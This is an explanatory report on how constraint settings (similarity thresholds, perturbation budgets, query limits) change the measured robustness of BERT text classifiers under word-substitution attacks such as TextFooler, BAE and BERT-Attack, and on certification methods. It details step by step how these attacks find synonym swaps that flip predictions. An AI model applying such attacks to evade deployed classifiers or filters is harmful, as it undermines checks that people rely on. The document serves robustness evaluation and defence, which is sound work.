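# How attack constraints change the measured robustness of text classifiers

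## Word-substitution attacks and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, news items into topics, or emails into spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and output the highest-scoring one. Researchers usually judge classifiers by accuracy, the share of texts they label correctly in a test set not used for training.

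In this report, a classifier is robust if its prediction stays the same when a text is reworded without changing the correct label. Test-set accuracy does not measure this, so researchers use a word-substitution attack, a program that replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until the classifier's prediction becomes wrong. An altered text that causes a wrong prediction is called an adversarial example.

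The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change a classifier's answer by shifting a photograph's pixels too slightly for anyone to see. The altered photograph clearly still shows the same thing. But readers can always tell two different strings of words apart, so the invisible change "lacks a clear analog in text", as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) puts it.

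*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on their software library of the same name, includes an attack on the five-word film review "Perfect performance by the actor". The attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the classifier went from 99% confidence in "positive" to 100% confidence in "negative", which is plainly a mistake. If the attack had chosen "Dreadful" instead, it would still have changed only one word in five, but "negative" would have been the right answer.

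An attack therefore needs rules that accept "Spotless" and reject "Dreadful". People cannot review every candidate text, so a computer must be able to check the rules. Each rule is called a constraint, and an altered text counts as a valid attack only if it satisfies every constraint. A complete set of constraint values is called a setting.

### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that many later studies reuse. It uses the scores the classifier returns for submitted texts and has no access to the model's inner workings.

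TextFooler starts by working out which words the prediction depends on. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. Write F_Y(X) for the score of the correct label Y on the text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. The importance of w is then

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If deleting the word changes the predicted label to Z, TextFooler also adds the rise in Z's score, F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X), to the word's importance score. It then sorts the words by importance and removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, since replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical. The ranking makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues had the attack pick words at random instead, while altering the same share of them, the target model's accuracy on a set of news items was 80.8%, compared with 12.5% when the attack used the ranking.

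TextFooler next looks for replacements for the most important word among that word's 50 nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that place each word at a point in space. Ordinary embeddings can place opposites close together, because they are derived from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in one popular set of embeddings.

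Their remedy, counter-fitting, pulls the vectors of known synonyms together and pushes those of known antonyms apart until they are at right angles, while keeping each word's original neighbourhood as intact as possible. The known pairs, 31,828 of synonyms and 12,802 of antonyms, came from two lexical databases. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". This list is much better, but "afford" is not a synonym of "expensive", and an attack that takes 50 neighbours goes much further down the list than these five.

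TextFooler then discards candidates whose part of speech differs from that of the original word. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the text and encodes the result with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a whole text into one vector. If this vector is too far from the vector of the text used for comparison, TextFooler discards the candidate.

Finally, TextFooler chooses a replacement from the surviving candidates. If any of them flips the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and the attack ends in success. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The search is greedy, so it never returns to an earlier word. If it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the label, the attack on that text has failed.

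### What each constraint permits and forbids

Both of the similarity constraints usually rest on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some attacks set a maximum distance between word vectors instead of a minimum cosine similarity. Morris and colleagues show that the two rules are equivalent for vectors of length 1, because the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v). A minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 is then the same as a maximum distance of 1. Sentence encodings are also compared by angular similarity, which is one minus the angle divided by 180 degrees. Two vectors 60 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.5 but an angular similarity of 0.67, so a threshold is hard to interpret without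 knowing which scale it uses.

The word-similarity threshold is the lowest cosine similarity allowed between the embeddings of a word and its replacement. Suppose "perfect" and "spotless" have a similarity of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 permits the swap and a threshold of 0.7 forbids it, regardless of how the classifier would label the changed text.

The perturbation budget limits how much of the text the attack may change. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, define the share of modified words as the number of positions where the two texts differ, divided by the length L:

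ρ = (number of positions i where wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ) / L.

The budget is the largest ρ that the setting allows. One swap in the film review gives ρ = 1/5, so a 10% budget allows no changes there, but it allows 21 in a 215-word review. Many attacks have no budget, and Li and colleagues note that some will change every word in a sentence if needed to succeed.

The candidate limit is the largest number of replacements that the attack may try at each position. If "spotless" is the thirtieth-nearest neighbour of "perfect", a limit of 50 includes it and a limit of 10 excludes it. The number of permitted texts depends on both the limit and the budget. "By" and "the" are stop words, so only three words of the review can be changed. With 50 candidates for each, and before any similarity filter, a budget of one word allows 150 altered sentences, a budget of two allows 7,650, and a budget of three allows 132,650.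 The set of permitted texts is the search space, and the procedure for exploring it is the search method.

The sentence-similarity threshold applies to the text as a whole. It sets the lowest similarity allowed between the encodings of the altered text and the text it is compared with. Whether an altered text passes can depend on whether it is compared with the original or with the previous version. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, a review might have a similarity of 0.9 to the original after one swap. After a second swap, its similarity might be 0.9 to the once-altered version but only 0.75 to the original, so it passes only if it is compared with the once-altered version.

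TextFooler's description is ambiguous on this point. Jin and colleagues describe in words a comparison with the source text, but their pseudocode compares each new version with the one before it. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that the implementation also compares each version only with the previous one, so the finished text can end up much further from the original than the threshold suggests. TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the sentence check entirely for texts under 15 words, such as the film review.

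The last constraint, the query limit, caps how many times the attack may query the classifier and is unrelated to meaning. TextFooler uses one query for the unaltered film review and five for the deletions before it tries any replacements. Testing fifty candidates for "perfect" could bring the total from six to 56. A limit of 20 would stop the attack partway through those candidates, perhaps before it tried "spotless", which every other constraint permits. Li and colleagues support such a limit, arguing that almost no model can keep its accuracy against an attacker with unlimited attempts.

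### From attacks to percentages

Studies of these attacks often report several measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered test texts. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack succeeds. Researchers normally attack only the texts that the classifier originally got right, since it already misclassifies the others. Accuracy under attack is the classifier's accuracy after a particular attack has been run.

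Robust accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly under every alteration the constraints allow. Counting the film review as robust with a budget of three words would require knowing that, of the 132,650 sentences, every one that passes the similarity filters keeps the label "positive". TextFooler would make at most 156 queries before stopping, so it can miss a successful combination. Accuracy under attack is therefore always equal to or higher than robust accuracy in the same setting. Certified accuracy is the share of texts for which researchers can prove that no permitted alteration changes the label.

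Some papers report the success rate and others the accuracy under attack, but the conversion is simple:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 news items. Their classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.57%, so it classified about 946 items correctly before the attack. The attack succeeded on 84.99% of those, or about 804, which left about 142 correctly classified and an accuracy under attack of about 14.2%.

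The formula is exact only if clean accuracy and success rate are measured on the same texts. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on a full test set (94.5%) but ran their attacks on a sample of 1,000 texts. Their success rate of 79.6% converts to 19.3% accuracy under attack, while they report 19.1%. That difference is harmless, but confusing success rate with accuracy under attack would be misleading because success rate doesn't account for clean accuracy. An attack that succeeds half the time reduces one classifier's accuracy from 94% to 47% and another's from 80% to 40%.

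### The usual test material

Four English datasets appear repeatedly in research on these attacks. AG News contains short news items, each with a headline and a description, labelled by topic: world, sports, business, or science and technology. IMDB contains full-length film reviews labelled positive or negative. Yelp contains customer reviews, where one or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive. MR, for "movie review", contains single sentences from film reviews, also labelled positive or negative.

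The model under attack is nearly always BERT, a language model from 2018. It learns general patterns from a large body of text, and researchers then train it further on labelled examples of the task. The usual version has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The table shows the results Jin and colleagues got in 2019 when they ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

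| Dataset | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

BERT looks fragile on these numbers, but the AG News result varies between studies. For TextFooler against BERT on that dataset, Jin and colleagues report 12.5%, Hauser and colleagues 14.2% and Li and colleagues 19.1%. Each team trained its own copy of the model and drew its own sample of texts. Li and colleagues also capped the share of words that the attack could change, which Jin and colleagues had not done. The percentages alone don't show how much of the spread comes from the models and how much from the attack's rules. Similarly, a single robustness figure doesn't show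 how much of the result is due to the classifier and how much to the setting in which it was tested.

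## The constraints that published attacks and benchmarks set

Robustness studies reuse several word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler, each with its own constraint settings. The attacks differ, among other things, in where they get their replacement words.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the genetic attack, which keeps a population of 60 altered texts and recombines the most promising ones for up to 20 generations. Like TextFooler, it uses counter-fitted embeddings, but it considers only a word's eight nearest neighbours and keeps the four that a language model ranks highest in context. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), a 2019 attack, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database.

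Two attacks use BERT to propose replacement words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and collects the words that BERT predicts for the gap. These predictions fit the sentence but need not be synonyms. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may well suggest "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word visible so that the predictions stay closer to it, and in sentiment tasks it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

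The last attack, A2T, comes from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021). Yoo and Qi wanted to train classifiers on adversarial examples, which requires a great many of them, so the attack had to use little computation. Like earlier attacks, it uses counter-fitted embeddings, but it replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can occupy 9 GB of graphics memory, with DistilBERT, a smaller encoder that needs a tenth as much.

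For each of these attacks, TextAttack has a ready-made script, called a recipe, that sets the search method and the constraints. Yoo and Qi ran the older attacks through TextAttack, as did Li and colleagues in their 2021 benchmark of defences. The table therefore gives the recipes' values for the genetic attack, TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack, and the papers' own values for A2T and the benchmark.

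| Attack or benchmark | Source of replacements | Candidate limit | Word similarity | Sentence similarity | Perturbation budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | Counter-fitted embeddings | 8 | Distance at most 0.5 (cosine 0.75 if squared) | None | 20% |
| PWWS (2019) | WordNet | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| TextFooler (2019) | Counter-fitted embeddings | 50 | Cosine at least 0.5 | USE, angular, at least 0.841 | None |
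| BAE (2020) | BERT predictions | 50 | None | USE, cosine, at least 0.936 | None |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT predictions | 48 | None | USE, cosine, at least 0.2 | 40% |
| A2T (2021) | Counter-fitted embeddings | No value in main text | No value in main text | DistilBERT, no value in main text | No value in main text |
| Li and colleagues' benchmark (2021) | GloVe embeddings or BERT predictions | 50 | None listed | USE, at least 0.84 | 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDB |

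### The same candidate limit, different candidates

TextFooler and BAE both try up to 50 words per position, but TextFooler takes them from the original word's neighbours in an embedding space built to bring synonyms together, while BAE takes BERT's most likely predictions for that position. Yoo and Qi's experiments give an idea of how much the source matters. They built a second version of A2T that takes its candidates from BERT and keeps the same types of constraint. Against a normally trained BERT classifier, the original version succeeded on 42.9% of IMDB reviews and the BERT-based version on 76.6%. On MR the rates were 20.9% and 37.7%. Yoo and Qi suspect that some of the extra successes are spurious, because BERT's suggestions can change the text's meaning.

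The 2021 benchmark has a similar problem. According to the paper, TextFooler and PWWS both draw their candidates from the nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of ordinary word embeddings. GloVe replaces WordNet in PWWS and the counter-fitted embeddings in TextFooler. Li and colleagues concede that a word's 50 nearest neighbours are not guaranteed to be synonyms, especially with GloVe. Results for "TextFooler" in the benchmark and in the original paper may thus come from different search spaces, even though both limit the candidates to 50.

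### Recipes that depart from the papers

TextFooler's word-similarity threshold has two published values. Jin and colleagues report 0.7 and say that this value, together with 50 neighbours, balances diversity against similarity. TextAttack's recipe uses 0.5 because, according to a comment in the recipe, TextFooler's released code and some empirical results support the lower value. An attack reimplemented from the paper will therefore be stricter than TextAttack's version.

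The genetic attack's word threshold is ambiguous for another reason. Alzantot and colleagues describe a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.5, which corresponds to a minimum cosine of 0.875 for vectors of length 1. But the recipe that Morris and colleagues print calls the parameter "max_mse_dist", which suggests a squared distance, and a squared distance of 0.5 corresponds to a minimum cosine of 0.75. Researchers who quote 0.75 for this attack are using the second reading. Both readings are stricter than TextFooler's minimum cosine of 0.5.

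TextAttack's developers had to ask BERT-Attack's author for the settings they use, 48 candidates and a 40% budget. The author also explained that the similarity threshold had varied by dataset. It was between 0.4 and 0.7 on datasets like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 on datasets like MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. TextAttack uses 0.2 for every dataset because, its developers argue, an attacker could not work out the right threshold from the training data. On IMDB, this is far looser than any threshold the author reported using.

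The recipe also applies the threshold at a different point. The author filtered out dissimilar texts after the attack had finished, so a rejected text counted as a failure. The recipe rejects candidates during the search, so the attack can try others. The recipe's constraints omit the antonym filter that Li, Ma and colleagues describe for sentiment tasks. A swap of "good" for "bad" would probably get through, because the remaining check is a cosine threshold of only 0.2.

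The original PWWS attack also swaps named entities, such as people and places. According to TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API*, the toolkit's recipe leaves this out because it would need the whole dataset and the correct labels in advance. The recipe is therefore narrower than the published attack, whereas the changes to TextFooler's and BERT-Attack's thresholds make those recipes looser.

### Cosine and angular similarity

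TextFooler's odd-looking sentence threshold of 0.841 goes back to a slip in the original code. According to TextAttack's developers, Jin and colleagues' code took the angle in radians but left out the division by π (180 degrees), and accepted a text if one minus the angle was at least 0.5. The angle could therefore be up to 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees. On the correct angular scale, that limit is

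1 − 0.5/π = 0.841.

To compare this with the other attacks, it has to be on the cosine scale. If s is the angular similarity and c the cosine similarity, then

s = 1 − arccos(c)/π, and so c = cos(π(1 − s)).

For s = 0.841 the result is cos(0.5) = 0.878. The next table shows how wide an angle each threshold permits on each scale.

| Threshold | Largest angle if it is a cosine | Largest angle if it is angular |
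|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 144.0° |
| 0.5 | 60.0° | 90.0° |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 36.0° |
| 0.84 | 32.9° | 28.8° |
| 0.936 | 20.6° | 11.5° |

A similarity threshold of about 0.79 permits the same angle whether it is read as cosine or angular similarity. Above that value the angular reading is stricter, and below it the angular reading is looser. Confusing the two makes little difference at 0.8, but at 0.936, reading an angular threshold as a cosine threshold nearly doubles the permitted angle.

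This seems to have happened with BAE. Garg and Ramakrishnan state a cosine threshold of 0.8, which allows angles of up to 36.9 degrees. But their code builds on TextFooler's, and TextAttack's developers assumed it had inherited the missing π. If so, 0.8 meant an angle of at most 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees. The developers therefore corrected the threshold to 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936, which is an angular similarity. But TextAttack's recipe applies 0.936 as a cosine, which allows up to 20.6 degrees. BAE's threshold therefore differs between the paper, its original code (if the developers were right) and TextAttack.

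Li and colleagues' paper doesn't settle whether the benchmark's threshold of 0.84 is a cosine or an angular similarity. They describe the measure as cosine similarity, but say that the value follows Jin and colleagues and cite TextAttack, where the figure is angular. As a cosine, 0.84 gives a limit of 32.9 degrees, slightly looser than TextFooler's, while as an angular similarity it gives almost exactly TextFooler's limit. They built their attacks on TextAttack, and its defaults favour the angular reading. The class documented in TextAttack's *universal sentence encoder* uses the angular scale by default, although the more general class that it extends, described in TextAttack's *sentence encoder*, defaults to cosine.

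The same doubt affects similarity scores that papers report as results. Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.57 between AG News items and the versions TextFooler produced against BERT, and they too call it cosine similarity. If 0.57 is a cosine, the angle is 55 degrees, nearly twice what the filter permits at each step, and the altered items are far from the originals. If Jin and colleagues computed the score with the same function as the filter, 0.57 means an angle of 0.43 radians, or about 25 degrees, and a cosine of 0.91, so the altered items are still fairly close to the originals.

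### Which text the encoder sees

Two attacks with the same threshold on the same scale can still differ in strictness, because they may encode different amounts of text. The TextFooler and BAE recipes encode a 15-word window around the changed word, while the BERT-Attack recipe encodes the whole text. In a 215-word review, one bad substitution should shift the encoding of the whole text much less than that of a 15-word window, so a threshold on the whole text is likely to be more forgiving in long reviews.

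The recipes also differ in which text they compare each changed version with. TextFooler's recipe uses the text just before the change, and BERT-Attack's uses the original. BAE's authors told TextAttack's developers that, like TextFooler, they had used the text just before each change, to make the comparison between the two attacks fair. The developers chose the original text for the BAE recipe instead.

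The BAE recipe, unlike the BERT-Attack recipe, shares TextFooler's exemption for texts under 15 words. BAE reports that the threshold of 0.1 it used for such texts almost always accepts the new version. The sentence threshold therefore had practically no effect on most of TREC, a dataset of short questions. BAE mentions that changing half of a TREC question means changing just three or four words, so the questions are typically well under 15 words long. AG News items and IMDB reviews are mostly long enough to avoid the exemption, but MR sentences average 20 words, and some will fall below 15.

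The constraint also depends on the encoder, because different encoders can give the same pair of texts different scores. TextAttack loads version 3 of USE by default, with a larger model as an option. A2T uses a DistilBERT model trained specifically to judge sentence similarity. A DistilBERT threshold and a USE threshold are therefore not interchangeable, even if both apply to cosine similarity.

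### Budgets and query limits in whole words

Li and colleagues allow attacks to change 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. They picked these values after testing a range, and they justify the difference by the length of the IMDB reviews. Their AG News items average 44 words and their IMDB reviews 208, so an attack can change about 13 words in an average news item and 21 in an average review. The IMDB limit is tighter as a share of the text but allows about eight more changes. The number of changes may matter more than the share for an attack that needs to find a few words the prediction depends on.

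Budgets vary just as much in other papers. On IMDB, Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words and let the attack change up to 20% of them, or 20 words. They allowed 25% on SNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. There the attack could change only the second sentence of each pair, which averages nine words, so the budget was about two words. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and 70% of the sentence pairs, a gap they attribute to length. They acknowledge that a higher budget would have raised the success rate and lowered the quality of the altered texts.

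A budget restricts an attack only when the attack would otherwise exceed it. BERT-Attack's author called the 40% budget trivial because most attacks need only a few changes, and said it mainly saved queries on very hard texts. The benchmark allows changes to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, which is more than the 22.0% and 6.1% that TextFooler changes on average without a budget. These budgets therefore affect the texts on which TextFooler needs far more changes than average.

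The benchmark also limits queries to the candidate limit times the length of the text. That gives 50 × 44 = 2,200 queries for an average news item and 50 × 208 = 10,400 for an average review. TextFooler can hardly reach these limits. Even if a 44-word item contained only a single stop word, the queries for the original text, the deletions and the replacements would add up to at most

1 + 44 + 43 × 50 = 2,195.

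In a 208-word review, five stop words are enough to keep the total below 10,400 queries, so the query limit barely constrains greedy attacks of this kind.

The query limit restricts attacks that search more thoroughly. In a comparison by Li, Ma and colleagues, the genetic attack averaged 3,495 queries on AG News and 6,493 on IMDB. The AG News figure is well over the benchmark's limit for an average text in that dataset, while the IMDB figure is under the limit for an average IMDB text. Li and colleagues tried the genetic attack and another population-based attack for the benchmark, but left them out because they were slow and did poorly under the query limit. The benchmark's accuracy figures therefore measure robustness to greedy attacks, and an attacker willing to make more queries might find successful texts that these attacks miss.

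### Stated, inherited and missing values

The papers vary in how fully they report their attack settings. Alzantot and colleagues list nearly all of theirs in two sentences, including the population size. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the candidate limit and the threshold in the paper, but TextAttack's developers learned by email about the window, the rule for short texts and the comparison with the previous version. Li and colleagues state four constraints for their benchmark. They don't list a word-similarity threshold, though their TextFooler may still apply one if they kept that part of the recipe.

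Missing constraint values are a particular problem when a paper uses the constraints to explain a result. Yoo and Qi remark that A2T's success rates look low because they "applied strict constraints", but they don't give the thresholds in the main text. Against ordinarily trained BERT on MR, A2T succeeded on 20.9% of the texts and TextFooler on 91.6%. Both attacks use counter-fitted embeddings and a part-of-speech check, but they rank words differently and use different encoders. Without the thresholds, a reader can't tell how much of the 70-point gap is due to stricter constraints.

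Papers also adopt many constraint values without stating them. A user can run any TextAttack recipe by name, and the recipe sets every threshold, window and exemption. The TextFooler recipe, for example, uses a word threshold of 0.5 and an angular sentence threshold of 0.841, and it skips the sentence check for short texts. A paper that reports only that it ran "TextFooler" through the toolkit leaves these settings unstated, and some of them differ from those in the paper it will cite for the attack. To reconstruct the settings, a reader would need the toolkit version and any changes to the recipe.

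TextAttack's developers do not present these values as a standard. In *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, they urge researchers to be extremely careful about the quality of the altered texts and recommend deriving thresholds from human evaluation. The recipes for TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack instead take their thresholds from the original papers, the original code or the authors' emails.

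## What theory says about looser and tighter constraints

Published constraint settings differ in almost every value. Experiments can measure how those differences affect a particular classifier, but some effects follow from the definitions alone and hold for every classifier.

### The set of allowed alterations

Let x be a text and x′ an altered version with the same number of words. Write b for the perturbation budget, counted here in words, t for the word-similarity threshold and s for the sentence-similarity threshold. The setting (b, t, s) allows a set of texts A(x; b, t, s), which contains every x′ that meets these conditions:

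- x′ differs from x in at most b positions;
- cos(wᵢ, w′ᵢ) ≥ t at every changed position i;
- sim(x, x′) ≥ s for the text as a whole.

The classifier is robust on x in this setting if it labels every text in the set correctly. Now suppose a researcher loosens the setting to (b*, t*, s*), where b* ≥ b, t* ≤ t and s* ≤ s. Two lines prove that robust accuracy cannot rise:

1. Every x′ that meets the stricter limits also meets the looser ones, so A(x; b, t, s) ⊆ A(x; b*, t*, s*).
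2. A classifier that is correct on the whole larger set is correct on the smaller one, so every text that counts as robust in the looser setting also counts as robust in the stricter one.

Loosening a constraint therefore lowers robust accuracy or leaves it unchanged. The proof does not rank two settings when one is looser on one constraint and stricter on another. For example, a 10% budget with a word threshold of 0.5 and a 30% budget with a threshold of 0.8 allow different sets of altered texts, and neither set necessarily contains the other.

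The proof also needs each constraint to be a fixed limit. The genetic attack, for example, keeps only the best four of a word's eight nearest neighbours. If a researcher widens the search to 20 neighbours, the best four may all be new words, in which case the attack loses its old candidates.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that checking each substitution against the previous version of a text makes the set of allowed texts hard to define, because changing one word can permit or forbid changes to others. The meaning can also drift if an attack replaces the same word repeatedly. When Jia and colleagues linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its allowed neighbours, 19,122 words ended up in a single connected group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore check every substitution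 against the original text.

### Why accuracy under attack can rise

Loosening a constraint can raise accuracy under attack, because that accuracy depends on which texts the search tries. In a constructed example, a greedy attack may change both words of the positive phrase "superb cast". The classifier labels a text positive if its score for that label is above 0.5. The strict setting allows "great" for "superb" and "crew" for "cast", and the looser setting also allows "fine" for "superb".

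| Text | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb cast | 0.90 |
| great cast | 0.70 |
| fine cast | 0.60 |
| great crew | 0.40 |
| fine crew | 0.55 |

In the strict setting, the attack changes "superb" to "great", then "cast" to "crew", and succeeds. In the looser setting, it picks "fine" instead of "great" because that lowers the score more, but it then cannot get the score below 0.55. "Great crew" is still allowed, but a greedy search never goes back to try it. The classifier therefore looks robust on this phrase in the looser setting, although it is not robust in either.

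A query limit can have the same effect. Suppose TextFooler attacks the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" with a limit of 40 queries and uses six of them to rank the words. With ten candidates per word, it can test all ten for "perfect" and all ten for the next word. With 50 candidates per word, it runs out of queries on "perfect" before reaching a second word. The benchmark by Li and colleagues reduces this risk by making the query limit proportional to the candidate limit.

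*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how much greedy search misses. It compares several search methods that use the same candidates, at most five per word, and can change at most 25% of the words. The paper's own method keeps several promising altered texts at each step, where TextFooler keeps one, and looks ahead when choosing the next position. On 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly, TextFooler's search succeeded on 71.4% and the paper's method on 89.9%. So of the 286 reviews on which TextFooler failed, at least 185 had an adversarial example that satisfied every constraint.

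### How fast the set grows

The benchmark's 30% budget on AG News allows 13 changes in a 44-word item, while a 10% budget would allow four. If an attack can replace m words and has v candidates for each, the number of altered texts with at most b changes is

N(b) = Σ C(m, k) · vᵏ, summed over k = 1, …, b,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions from m. The table assumes that all 44 words are replaceable, that each has 50 candidates and that no similarity filter applies.

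| Budget in words | Altered texts with at most that many changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 13 | 6.4 × 10³² |

Raising the budget from four words to 13 multiplies the number of allowed texts by about 7.5 × 10²⁰, but TextFooler makes only about 2,200 queries on such a text under either budget. A stricter word-similarity threshold reduces the number of allowed texts by lowering v, the number of candidates per word. If v falls from 50 to five, the number of texts with exactly four changes falls by a factor of 10⁴, and the number with exactly 13 changes by a factor of 10¹³.

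These counts don't show how far robust accuracy falls, because a single misclassified text makes the classifier non-robust on x, however many others it classifies correctly. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random alterations for each of 1,000 test texts, again with a 25% budget. For 90.66% of the IMDB reviews, they estimate that BERT correctly labels more than nine in ten of the allowed alterations. Yet their search found an adversarial example for 89.9% of the reviews it attacked. Most reviews thus have adversarial examples, but these make up a small part of the allowed set, so the effect of a given change of setting has to be measured.

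### Two classifiers whose curves cross

Yang and colleagues define a text's maximum robustness radius as the largest number of word substitutions that leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged, whichever words the attacker changes. Robust accuracy at a budget of b words is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a radius of at least b.

This makes it easy to construct two classifiers whose ranking depends on the budget. Suppose both classify nine out of ten 44-word texts correctly, and those nine texts have the following radii:

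- Classifier A: 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4
- Classifier B: 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12

| Budget in words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy of B | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A wins by 40 points with a 5% budget, which allows two changes, but B wins by 20 points with a 10% budget, which allows four. Both curves fall as the budget grows, as the proof requires, but at different rates. Testing only one budget would therefore identify a winner without showing that the other budget reverses the result.

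### Bounds from above and below

Computing the exact radius is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as texts get longer. Researchers therefore bracket robust accuracy from two sides. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on a text, and a certificate proves that it is. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The monotonicity proof implies that an adversarial example with two changed words remains valid at every larger budget and every looser threshold, though it may break a stricter rule. A certificate remains valid in every stricter setting, but it does not cover the texts that a looser rule adds.

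A single attack run can give lower bounds on vulnerability at several word budgets if its report records how many words each successful attack changed. In *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024), TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 65.2% of AG News texts, and 17.0% of those successes changed only one word. At least 0.652 × 0.170 = 11.1% of the texts would therefore still be vulnerable with a one-word budget. The same calculation gives 35.6% on MR.

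Xu and colleagues also built an attack that changes exactly one word, and it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts. It chooses from 50 words that flip many predictions and tries them in every position, however little they resemble the words they replace. So a classifier can still be very vulnerable to an attack limited to one word if there is no word-similarity threshold.

### Interval bound propagation

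A certificate has to cover sets of alterations far too large to test one by one. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, the attacker could replace any number of words, under rules adapted from the genetic attack, and the median IMDB review had 10³¹ allowed alterations.

Their method, interval bound propagation, works with ranges of numbers:

1. At each position, it takes the vectors of the original word and all its allowed replacements, and records the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
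2. For each layer of the network, it calculates the lowest and highest output that any input within the ranges could produce.
3. It checks the range of the final score. If even the worst value gives the correct label, no allowed alteration can change the prediction.

The ranges can be too wide. Suppose a one-word text has two allowed words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier outputs "positive" if the coordinates add up to more than 0.5. Each word's coordinates add up to 1, so both words are classified as positive. But the box also contains (0, 0), which is neither word's vector and adds up to 0, so the method does not certify the text even though the classifier is robust on it. However, the method never certifies a text if an allowed alteration would change the classifier's output.

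Jia and colleagues compared ways of training a convolutional network, a type of classifier that processes short runs of words. They used 1,000 IMDB reviews to measure its accuracy under the genetic attack and its certified accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
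| To reduce the calculated worst-case error | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0% for the last network, but it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2% for the one trained on randomly altered texts. The low certified figure might reflect a fragile classifier, overly wide ranges or both. Training for certification also lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

The certificates hold for every budget, because the ranges let all the words change at once. For the same reason, the method can't certify a review for a budget of two substitutions if ten substitutions could change its label, even when no two can.

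### Randomized smoothing

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) includes a limit on the number of changed words in its proof. The paper builds a new classifier around an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of a text and randomly replaces the words in each copy with related words. The existing classifier labels each copy, and the new classifier returns the most common label.

Each word has its own list of possible random replacements, called a perturbation set. If an attacker changes "perfect" to "spotless", the random copies draw on the set for "spotless" instead. When the two sets have 95% of their words in common, the swap can change a label's share of the votes by at most five percentage points. For R changed words, the largest possible shift is

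q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R,

where q₁ to q_R are the R smallest overlaps among the text's words, each calculated for the worst allowed swap. The method certifies a text if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than 2q, because an attack could take q from one and add q to the other.

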